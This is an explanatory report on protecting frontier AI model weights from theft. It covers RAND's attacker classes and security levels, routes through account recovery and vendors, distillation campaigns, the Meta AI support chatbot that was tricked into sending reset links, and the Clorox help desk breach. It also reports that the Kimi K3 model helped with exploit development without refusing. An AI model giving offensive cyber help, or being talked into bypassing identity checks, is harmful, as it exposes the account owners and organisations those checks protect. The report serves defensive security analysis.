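# Security of frontier AI model weights: account recovery, vendor dependencies and protective architectures

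## Model weights, the copies that exist and the ways to reach them

Model weights are the numbers that store what an AI model learned during training. A frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the best systems of its day, has billions of them. Anyone who copies the files containing the weights can run the model on other machines, where its developer cannot see or block requests. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore keep the weights of their leading models closed. Customers send requests to a server and receive answers, but never receive the files.

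Protecting the files is largely ordinary computer security, which means controlling who can log in and what they can access. Attackers can also get in indirectly. Every developer needs an account recovery procedure for employees who lose a password or security key, and anyone who can fool that procedure gets the employee's access. Every developer also has vendor dependencies, meaning that it relies on outside companies for software, staff and computers. An attacker who breaks into one of those companies can sometimes use that access to break into the developer.

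Theft of weights means someone has taken a copy of the files. Two other kinds of incident can be mistaken for it. In one, an intruder uses a model without authorisation while it stays on its developer's servers, and the developer can stop this by cutting off access. In the other, a vendor loses data about the developer or its customers, and the model is untouched.

### What a thief needs besides the files

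To use stolen weights, a thief also needs the model's architecture, the fixed structure that determines how the numbers combine, and machines to run the model on. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the RAND report that supplies most of the field's vocabulary, counts these as the only two further requirements. Neither is much of an obstacle. The architecture is a small piece of information that many engineers must know to do their jobs, and a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. RAND, a US research organisation, put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words, though a thief still has to own or rent specialised chips.

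The developer paid far more for the same files. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old. Data and research cost extra. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up on protecting research know-how, compares the theft of training methods with the theft of weights. A thief needs chips, data and engineers to apply a stolen training method, but can immediately run a stolen model, train it further and profit from it without doing any research.

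The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. With a closed model, the company can filter requests, watch for abuse and ban accounts. Models with published weights suggest what happens without that control. Users can remove their safety constraints, and Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, called those models' safeguards "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026).

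The size of model weights helps the defender. RAND assumes that a frontier model takes up terabytes of storage and that the figure will grow. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, which take about four and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second and a little under half an hour over ten gigabits. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) says that weights are harder to steal than customer records because the attacker has to move so much data out, and a partial copy is worth far less than a whole one. As the paper's title indicates, a thief can respond by compressing the files first.

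### Where the copies are

A developer always has more than one copy of a model's weights. RAND names five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, internal company use, the service offered to the public, and installations that a separate organisation runs on its own premises.

Training a large model takes thousands of processors weeks or months, and some of them fail during the run. The training program therefore periodically saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the current weights, so that the run can restart from there. A late checkpoint is almost as good as the finished model. The training program, the engineers who manage the run and the administrators of the storage system can all read it. If a cloud company owns the machines, it is a custodian, meaning an organisation whose hardware holds the weights, and some of its staff may also have the technical means to read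 them.

When training ends, the finished weights go into longer-term storage, normally encrypted and backed up. A person who reaches the files at this stage should be unable to read them without the key. The people and programs that can obtain the key include the software that later loads the model onto other machines.

Researchers then test the model and fine-tune it (train it a little further for some purpose), and each experiment can leave behind another complete set of weights. Copies multiply with the least supervision at this stage. RAND lists several risky kinds of extra copy, including local copies kept by research teams, leftover training files, and copies that researchers meant to delete but forgot. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while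 others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

To answer customers, the developer loads the weights into the memory of many servers at once. Customers see only the model's replies, but the serving software, the operating system beneath it and anyone who controls either can in principle read the weights, because a processor ordinarily needs them unencrypted to compute with them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes an attacker who has already compromised such a server and can reach the unencrypted weights. LeftoverLocals, a flaw made public in January 2024, let one program read data that another had left in a graphics processor's memory, and RAND notes that this data might include weights. The developer cannot disconnect these servers from the network, because a commercial model has to be online all day.

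In an on-premises installation, a separate organisation runs the model, so that organisation's administrators and security habits matter as much as the developer's.

Neglected copies have caused losses in other industries. RAND cites Uber, where attackers reached user data through database backups kept in a less secure environment than the main system. It also cites Microsoft, which in 2023 accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, 19 times the size of the two-terabyte model above, because a single access token carried wider permissions than intended. Large file sizes slow a thief who has to move data out through a monitored network, but they offer much less protection when a misconfigured system lets anyone download the data.

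### Logins, tokens and keys

Every person or program with legitimate access to the weights must prove it is authorized. A person does this with an authenticator, such as a password, a code from a phone app, or a hardware security key that plugs into the computer. Multi-factor authentication requires two or more of these together. It stops an attacker who has only guessed a password, but the common versions fail against a fake login page that collects both the password and the code. RAND mentions a criminal service that could defeat multi-factor authentication and reportedly cost $400 a month. Hardware keys resist fake login pages, and RAND expects them for sensitive access from the second of its five security levels upwards.

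After a user logs in, the service issues a session token, a piece of data that it accepts in place of another login until the token expires. Without one, users would have to identify themselves again at every click. The token works for anyone who holds it, so a thief who copies one before it expires may need neither the password nor the hardware key.

Programs also have accounts, including the job that moves a finished model from storage to a server. Nobody is there to touch a security key, so the account depends on a secret that the program stores or can fetch. Such secrets often leak. RAND cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 code submissions on GitHub, the code-sharing site, contained an unprotected secret, and reports that dozens of administrator keys for Amazon's cloud had turned up in public software packages.

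Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a short string of data, can restore it. According to RAND, many experts think it infeasible to leak a whole model through a side channel, a physical trace such as a machine's electricity use or radio emissions, because these channels carry so little data. However, they can carry enough to leak a key. The large size that helps protect the weights therefore does not protect the keys, passwords and tokens that give access to them, and RAND's highest security level rules out any means of recovering a lost key.

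The principle of least privilege limits the damage when one of these small secrets is lost or stolen. Each person and program gets only the access its task requires. A server that answers customers needs to load the weights but not to send them anywhere. RAND lists the principle among the basic measures at its lowest security level.

### RAND's attackers, routes and levels

RAND drew its framework from published sources and interviews with 32 experts (its conclusion says 31), including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The framework sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each class has a rough headcount, timescale and budget, and all the abilities of the classes below it. Each also has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes a system that can probably stop operations of that class.

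| Class | Effort behind one operation | Who this includes | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional with their own tools, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets | SL2 |
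| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with methods years ahead of public knowledge | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 |

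The third row groups outside criminal gangs with a company's own employees because, according to RAND, defending against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures only partly overlap. A company at SL2 therefore has no assurance against its own staff, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for such a company. The assurance is also weaker at SL5 than at SL4. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading states, whereas SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim the same about those states' top-priority operations.

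RAND then listed the routes by which any of these attackers might reach the weights, 38 in all. They fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
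- physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, which runs from bribery and extortion to planting a job candidate

RAND listed a route if it found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought the route new but likely, or if several experts reported uses that had never become public. The experts then rated how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

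These scores estimate the chance that a single operation gets an attacker closer to the weights of an average technology company with only basic defences, not the chance that the attacker steals them. Most experts commented on a minority of the routes, and RAND describes the published figures as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not a calculated average. The scores nevertheless determine where a defence enters the framework's scale, which is the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route it protects against. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker classes of attacker and higher for the state-backed ones, so a company that worries only about criminals could reasonably ignore those routes.

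The levels are cumulative, and the cost rises steeply. SL1 and SL2 consist largely of ordinary good practice, including keeping weights only on servers, never on laptops. SL3 reduces the number of ways to access the weights and requires two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose everything. SL4 requires four layers and moves critical protections from software into hardware. SL5 requires eight, along with a completely isolated network for weights that are not in production use, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their views on the highest levels ranged from the belief that SL3 measures would stop everyone to the belief that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

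RAND lists account recovery under the bypass category, as one of several alternative ways of logging in. The others are urgent access that skips the usual authorisation and an administrator's power to enter another user's account. RAND sees no inherent reason for these paths to be weaker than the main login, but finds that organisations often neglect them. Finding such a gap takes patience, but exploiting it should be fairly easy. In one of RAND's examples, attackers compromised the software company Citrix by trying passwords against an older email interface.

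Vendor dependencies fall mainly under supply chain attacks. RAND distinguishes the services and equipment an organisation uses, the outside code it builds into its own, and the vendors that hold its information. Attackers can start with a vendor whose work is unrelated to the data they reach. Those who broke into the US retailer Target first got into a heating and air-conditioning contractor, then used its access to Target's network to reach customer data.

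The experts' opinions varied relatively little on the conventional digital categories, which include the bypass routes, but varied widely on supply chains. RAND's warning about neglected logins therefore has broad support among them, while its feasibility scores for vendor attacks do not show how much they disagreed. A developer cannot make up for a weakness in either area by spending more elsewhere, because the categories often work as independent paths to the same files. A system with excellent defences against malicious code is still open to someone who gets in through a contractor's account.

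Although the levels rest heavily on judgement, they have become the common yardstick. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a detection scheme meant to move a system from SL3 to SL4 by lengthening the time a covert copy would take from minutes or hours to days or years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same five attacker classes to research secrets, with 44 attack routes instead of 38. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times also used the scale, citing two unnamed people when it reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3.

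### The public record of thefts

Little public information exists about stolen weights, which fits a wider pattern. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes evidence on AI risks in general as slow to appear and hard to assess.

In 2024, RAND knew of one clear case and one arguable case of a leading model leaking permanently. It cites press accounts of Meta's Llama, which appeared online in March 2023, and of a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Calling these cases leaks does not establish how the files got out or whether anyone broke in to get them.

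Such a short list is weak evidence that thefts are rare. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer would not find anything missing. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most long-running intrusions of this kind last for years before anyone discovers them. Nearly everything known about how attackers get past logins and through vendors comes from break-ins at other organisations, where the attackers wanted customer records, source code or money.

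## How the threat to model weights differs from the threat to an ordinary account

Most publicly documented break-ins hit ordinary accounts, so a developer that wants to learn from them needs to know how its own position differs. Security engineers start such comparisons with a threat model. A simple one lists the asset being defended, the attacker, the access a captured account gives, the harm that would follow, and the burden the defender will accept to prevent it.

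| | Consumer account | Company email account | Account that can reach weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | One person's messages, photos and payment details | Internal documents, and often the power to reset other passwords | Files that contain the whole model |
| Likely attacker | Criminals who try many accounts and keep whichever open | Criminal groups, industrial spies, some states | The same, plus top-priority state operations and the developer's own staff |
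| Access gained | One customer's data | One employee's mail and shared files, and a starting point for going further | The weights, at once or after a few more steps |
| Harm | Mostly limited to one person, and often reversible | Fraud, leaked secrets, a wider break-in | Permanent loss of control over the model, with some of the harm falling on the public |
| Acceptable cost | A small sum per request, with few customers turned away | Some hours of delay for an employee | Days of delay and checks in person |

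### Users, attackers and mistakes

A large consumer service has millions of users, and its staff know almost none of them. It has to settle recovery requests quickly and cheaply, mostly by automatic rules. Far fewer people need access to model weights. If fifty employees have access, a manager who knows the employee making a recovery request can check each one face to face.

A criminal who steals consumer accounts usually gives up on a difficult one, because the next is worth about as much. Someone who wants a particular model has few substitutes for it, and RAND's top class of attacker can spend years trying to get it. RAND warns against judging a system's safety by the price of an attack. An analyst might put the cost of a new way into the Chrome browser at $500,000, but a state that has already paid for one can use it again for much less. An attacker who keeps trying is also more likely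 to succeed. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will work.

Strangers are the main danger to a consumer account, but the main danger at a frontier developer may be its own employees. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, cites Linwei Ding, who took large volumes of confidential information, much of it about AI chips, from Google while working there in 2022 and 2023. Ding's conviction in January 2026 was the first on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act. A stricter recovery procedure would not stop an insider like Ding, because it checks identity and an insider's identity is genuine.

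After most account thefts, the provider can undo part of the damage by returning the account to its owner, cancelling the thief's session tokens and sometimes refunding stolen money. An AI developer can do the same for an engineer's account, but it cannot recall or alter a copy of the weights that the thief has already taken.

Wrongly refusing a legitimate user also has different consequences for a laboratory than for a consumer service. A customer who cannot get back into an account may leave for a competitor, and a big service can make that mistake many thousands of times a year. A laboratory that refuses an engineer usually loses only some of that person's work until someone confirms who they are. The harm is greater when the company urgently needs the engineer to repair a failing system, and emergency access exists for that case.

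### Weighing wrong acceptances against wrong refusals

Every recovery policy lets in some impostors and turns away some rightful users, and a rule that reduces one mistake usually increases the other. A defender can compare policies by their expected loss over a period such as a year:

expected loss = (fraudulent requests × chance of acceptance × loss) + (genuine requests × chance of refusal × cost)

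The following figures are invented. A strict policy accepts 1% of impostors and refuses 20% of rightful users, while a loose one accepts 5% of impostors and refuses 5% of rightful users. A consumer service receives 10,000 fraudulent and 1,000,000 genuine requests. It loses $500 for each impostor it accepts and $50 for each rightful user it refuses. A laboratory receives 5 fraudulent and 50 genuine requests. It loses $100 million for each impostor it accepts and $10,000 for each rightful user it refuses.

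| | Loss from impostors | Cost of refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer service, strict | $50,000 | $10 million | $10.05 million |
| Consumer service, loose | $250,000 | $2.5 million | $2.75 million |
| Laboratory, strict | $5 million | $100,000 | $5.1 million |
| Laboratory, loose | $25 million | $25,000 | about $25 million |

The strict policy costs the consumer service more than three times as much as the loose one, but it cuts the laboratory's expected loss by about four-fifths. It would therefore be a mistake for a laboratory to copy the recovery rules of a well-run consumer service, even though those rules are right for the service.

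The result does not depend on the $100 million figure. Moving from the loose policy to the strict one lowers the chance of accepting an impostor by 4 percentage points and raises the chance of refusing a rightful user by 15. The strict policy is therefore cheaper whenever the number of fraudulent requests times the loss from accepting one is more than 3.75 times the number of genuine requests times the cost of refusing one. For the laboratory, this is true if each accepted impostor causes a loss above $375,000. The threshold for the consumer service is $18,750, far above its loss of $500.

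The $100 million figure is based on every accepted impostor stealing the weights. In practice, other barriers may still stop an impostor who has recovered an account. If only one accepted impostor in 20 copied the weights, the average loss would fall to $5 million, still 13 times the threshold.

A more serious weakness is that the example uses the same error rates for both organisations. A check that stops 99% of ordinary fraudsters may do much worse against a state agency that has studied the company for months. If such attackers passed the strict check 20% of the time, the laboratory's expected loss would be about $100 million. The error rate that matters to a laboratory is the one for its most capable likely attacker. That rate is also the hardest to measure, because there are only a handful of attempts a year.

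A laboratory, however, can afford to reduce both errors at once. It could have someone check each applicant carefully for $1,000 per request, or $55,000 for all 55 requests. The same checks would cost the consumer service over $1 billion.

Finally, a company that counts only its own losses will choose too low a figure, because its accounts don't include harm to outsiders. RAND cites the security of the wider public, as well as the developer's commercial interest, as a reason to protect weights.

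Strict account recovery costs little, so it is justified even if stolen weights are worth far less than people suppose. RAND's highest security levels include isolated networks and specialised hardware, which are so expensive that a developer can justify them only if theft would be exceptionally harmful. There are three main reasons to doubt that it would be: rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, models with published weights catch up within months, and much of a developer's most valuable knowledge lies outside the weights.

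### Copying abilities through a model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Google researchers developed the technique in 2015, and companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Toner says it is now commonly used to produce training data. A competitor can distil a rival's model by opening accounts and saving the replies, in breach of the rival's terms of service. This is unauthorised use of the model, but the weights never leave the developer's servers. It is also not clearly theft in law. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that copyright does not cover what distillation copies and that patents are poorly suited to protecting it.

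The practice is widespread. Toner cites Anthropic's count of more than 16 million exchanges through over 24,000 accounts, which the company attributed to the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued a joint warning that named those three firms along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to train its Kimi models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that traffic passed through resellers to hide its origin and that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours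 of its release.

The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and SecureWorld notes that they presented no direct evidence of state direction. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the allegations and that none of the six companies responded to the outlet.

The numbers of accounts and exchanges measure how much material the companies collected, not how much it improved their models. In April, Toner judged that public information did not settle that question and thought it unlikely that distillation was the main reason Chinese developers keep pace. The agencies gave distillation much more weight. They called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the figure covers only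 the final training run, and that analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

Experiments give a better idea of what a student can learn. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on worked solutions from three commercial models. The student's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. With training on questions and final answers alone, it reached only 3%, so nearly all the gain came from the reasoning. On MATH, a harder set, the worked solutions raised accuracy to between 12% and 16%, but final answers alone raised it to 11%. The student was tiny by current standards, and a larger one might have learned more.

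*Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger result for one narrow skill. A student model trained on text generated by a teacher model recovered 96% of the teacher's particular mathematical reasoning ability. Students trained on the teacher's numerical scores for each possible next word recovered 56% with all the scores and 12% with only the highest ones. A provider that hides these scores therefore blocks only the less effective method, and an attacker can still train on the generated text.

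Distillation can thus copy a specific skill almost completely, but it is a much less effective substitute for the weights. Toner says it cannot steal a model wholesale, though it lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of building its own. The result also depends on how many answers the rival collects and how much computing power it has for training, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. Someone with the weights needs neither the answers nor the computing power for training, and gets every ability the model has, including those nobody thought to ask about. Distillation also works only on a model that will answer the rival's questions, whereas a thief inside the developer's network could take an unreleased one.

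The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made a similar point about quality in an April 2026 memo, saying that foreign actors could not reproduce the full capabilities of the American originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also doubted that the copies' abilities would last as detection improved, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. Kratsios has reasons to say so as an official defending American companies, but independent testing is consistent with his claim for at least one important ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American government institutes that test AI models, found Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at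 cyber tasks.

The objection does hold for part of the harm, which securing the weights does nothing to prevent. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a student model can pick up a dangerous skill without the teacher model's safeguards. In the same government tests, Kimi K3 helped with exploit development and offensive cyber operations without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

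A developer defending against distillation is also like the consumer service again, because it has a very large number of genuine users. Toner expects tighter controls to flag legitimate customers by mistake. The September advisory recommends secretly giving worse answers to suspected distillers, and The Next Web objects that every customer wrongly suspected would get them too, with no way to know. A developer may reasonably impose strict rules on the few people who can reach its weights but not on its customers.

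### How long a stolen model stays ahead

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the files for anyone to download, complicate the case for protecting weights. If an equally good model will be free in six months, a thief gains only a six-month advantage. RAND acknowledges that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value.

Estimates of the delay vary with the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index, a gap about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the American testing institute, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in an April 2026 evaluation. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on tests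 with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones, which may explain why the estimates differ. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure is probably closer to the real difference in ability.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that the delay was six to seven months for cyber capabilities, which matter more to public safety than general chat. Two months earlier, the British institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A model's chat and cyber abilities can differ widely. At its launch in July, Kimi K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking of Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026),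 but it did much worse in the government cyber tests.

These delays are measured from the release of the closed model. A thief could gain a longer lead by taking the weights earlier, during testing or from a late checkpoint. A thief who kept access to the network could also take each later model without waiting for open models to catch up. If the US agencies are right about how Moonshot and others train their models, open models catch up as quickly as they do partly because some are trained on closed models' answers, so better defences against distillation would lengthen the delays.

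The objection is right that stolen weights lose value quickly. A developer could reasonably spend much less on guarding a two-year-old model than its newest one, unless the old model has some dangerous ability that no public model has matched. But even if competition from open-weight models cut the laboratory's hypothetical $100 million loss by 99%, the remaining $1 million would still justify the strict policy for account recovery.

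### Know-how outside the weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND conclude that some algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, are in certain respects more strategically valuable than any single model. They report that such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months among language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023. Their example of an algorithmic insight is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had obtained the core technique before its publication could have used it to improve every language model they later trained, whereas a stolen model does not give that continuing advantage.

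Insights are also harder to guard than weights. Toner notes that an insight may fit in a single sentence, so it lacks the protection of a large file size, which slows the theft of weights. Toner adds that researchers often carry insights in their heads from one employer to the next. At a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, 20 experts consistently ranked human intelligence, which includes spies who cultivate employees, as the greatest threat to insights. Participants also said a valuable idea could escape through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

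Unlike stolen weights, a stolen insight can't be used immediately, and it may lose its value within weeks if another laboratory discovers the same thing. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them. Weights are also easier to protect, because most people who use a model never need to read the whole file, whereas many engineers need to know how the model works. RAND gave this as one of its two reasons for concentrating on weights in 2024. Security spending therefore probably achieves more if it goes to the weights first. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat adequate protection of the weights as a starting point for protecting insights, and suggest that a company might sensibly defend its weights against leading state groups while defending its insights only against individual professional hackers.

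The objection matters more when deciding which accounts need strict recovery. Toner reports that in 2023 an intruder reached OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company builds its technology. An ordinary email or chat account at a frontier developer can therefore hold very valuable secrets, even if it can't be used to reach the weights.

Extending the strict policy to those accounts costs more because many more employees have them. Suppose the invented laboratory received 1,000 genuine requests a year instead of 50, with the same 5 fraudulent ones. The strict policy would then pay for itself only if an accepted impostor cost more than $7.5 million, 20 times the earlier threshold. Some insights are surely worth that much, but most employees' mailboxes probably are not. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strong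 protection for insights is necessary and would slow research down, but they disagreed about whether the benefit outweighs the drawbacks in a particular company.

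## Account recovery as a second way to log in

Account recovery restores access for someone who has lost an authenticator. The company accepts a substitute, such as a code printed in advance or a check of an identity document, and the person then registers a new authenticator. If an impostor completes this process, the real employee may not notice.

### How recovery differs from login and enrolment

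The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes detailed rules on account recovery for federal agencies, which private companies can also adopt. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) distinguish recovery from more routine events by what the person can still prove.

| Event | What the person still has | What the service checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Every authenticator the login requires | Those authenticators | A session |
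| Password change | Another working authenticator | That authenticator | A new password |
| Enrolment of a new device | Working authenticators | A login as strong as the new device will allow, or the strongest the account has if that is weaker | An additional authenticator |
| Account recovery | Too few authenticators to log in at the required level | Recovery codes, a trusted contact, or the person's identity | New authenticators |

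People often use "password reset" for two different events. An employee who forgets a password but can still use a registered security key only needs a new password, and NIST does not count that as recovery. The key is still strong evidence of who is asking. An employee who has lost both the password and the key needs recovery, and the company's decision then depends entirely on the quality of the evidence used in their place.

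The rule for new devices protects accounts that already have strong logins. If an account uses two-factor login, someone who knows only the password cannot register their own security key. Recovery lacks this protection because it is meant for people who have lost the authenticators the rule requires.

### Why a strong login cannot make up for weak recovery

The argument for guarding recovery as carefully as login has two premises and a conclusion:

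1. Recovery gives a person the same access as login.
2. An attacker can try either one.
3. The account is therefore no harder to enter than the easier of the two.

Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance of defeating the login and an independent 5% chance of fooling the recovery procedure. The chance that both attempts fail is 0.999 × 0.95, or about 94.9%, so the attacker has about a 5.1% chance of getting in.

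| | Login defeated | Recovery fooled | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1% | 5% | 5.1% |
| Login ten times stronger | 0.01% | 5% | 5.0% |
| Recovery ten times stronger | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

A company that buys better security keys for everyone reduces only the 0.1% chance. The combined chance barely depends on whether the two are independent. It must be at least the larger of the two and at most their sum, so it lies between 5% and 5.1%.

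An attacker can also try impersonating different employees, and the chance that at least one attempt works rises with each person tried, as it does with repeated attempts on one target. With one independent attempt on each of 50 people, that chance is 92%, compared with 64% for 20 people. Making each attempt a tenth as likely to succeed lowers the chance for 50 people to 22%. These figures overstate the danger somewhat, because a support team that catches one impostor will probably be more careful with the next caller.

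RAND counts account recovery among the alternative ways to log in that organisations often neglect, and gives examples of exposed ones. In one, a hacker published more than half a million trivial passwords for internet-connected devices, taken from an old interface meant for technicians. In another, hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, left their server management consoles open to the internet without a password. None of RAND's examples of such logins is a failure of account recovery itself. Two cases that became public later are more relevant.

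### The Instagram takeovers

In December 2025, Meta announced an AI support assistant and promised it would make recovery "faster and simpler" for people locked out of Facebook or Instagram, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers to take* (2026). Recovering a valuable Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026).

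Attackers were able to use the new system to take over other people's Instagram accounts from April 17 to May 31, 2026, the dates given in Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026). The assistant could email a password reset link to a user who asked for one. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the software should have compared the requester's email address with the one on the account. Because of a bug, it skipped this check and sent the link to whatever address the requester supplied.

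This week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI* reports that Meta told Maine's attorney general it had notified at least 20,225 people. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives a higher figure, but the official filing is the better source. The Maine figure may still be too high. In the Nebraska letter, Meta called its count of 37 local users an upper bound because the rightful owners might have made some of the logins. The attackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Meta warned that they might also have entered Facebook and Threads accounts linked to the stolen ones.

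An attacker who used the stolen link to set a new password could log in only if the owner had never turned on two-factor authentication. Engadget initially reported that two-factor accounts were also compromised, but Krebs on Security reported that the attackers themselves said their method failed on those accounts. The flawed procedure replaced the password but left the second factor in place, so recovering a two-factor account did not give the same access as logging in.

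In its letter, Meta maintains that the AI tool "worked properly" and that the bug was in a separate piece of code. The security expert Bruce Schneier disagrees about what needs fixing. His *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that Meta has probably blocked one of many tricks, that nobody can block such tricks as a class, and that chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this job. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to persuade.

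If Meta's account is right, a human agent using the same software would have sent the same links. Comparing two email addresses takes no judgement, so ordinary software can do it every time, whatever the requester tells the assistant. Schneier's objection applies to any decision that Meta still leaves to the chatbot. A safer design would let a chatbot or a human agent handle the conversation but let neither skip the check.

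Meta switched the tool off the day it discovered the problem, cancelled the outstanding links and began reviewing similar recovery procedures on its other platforms. By then attackers had been able to exploit the bug for more than six weeks. A fraudulent recovery is hard to spot in a company's records because it looks like a successful request from a user who needed help.

### The Clorox help desk

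A laboratory's recovery procedure looks more like an employee help desk than like Instagram's system for the public. Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, had outsourced its help desk to the services company Cognizant for more than a decade. In July 2025 it sued Cognizant over a 2023 break-in that began at the help desk. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes the complaint.

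According to Clorox, someone posing as an employee called the help desk several times on August 11, 2023. Without checking who was calling, the agents reset the employee's passwords, reset the multi-factor authentication more than once, and changed the phone number that received login codes. In one partial transcript described in Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), the caller mentions having no password and the agent offers to provide one. Clorox's rules also required emails to the employee and their manager after a reset, but according to the complaint, nobody sent them.

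The intruder then used the account to gather information about the company and chose a second target, an employee in IT security. The same approach worked, and this account had privileged access to the network. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion within three hours but still had to take its systems offline and pause manufacturing. It puts the damage at $380 million, including $49 million for repairs.

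Cognizant rejects the blame. It says that Clorox hired it only for a narrow set of help desk services, that it performed them reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity, which it called "inept". *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation in March 2026 but let most of the case continue. That ruling does not settle who is right. If the transcripts of the recordings are accurate, the resets themselves are harder to dispute than who should pay for them.

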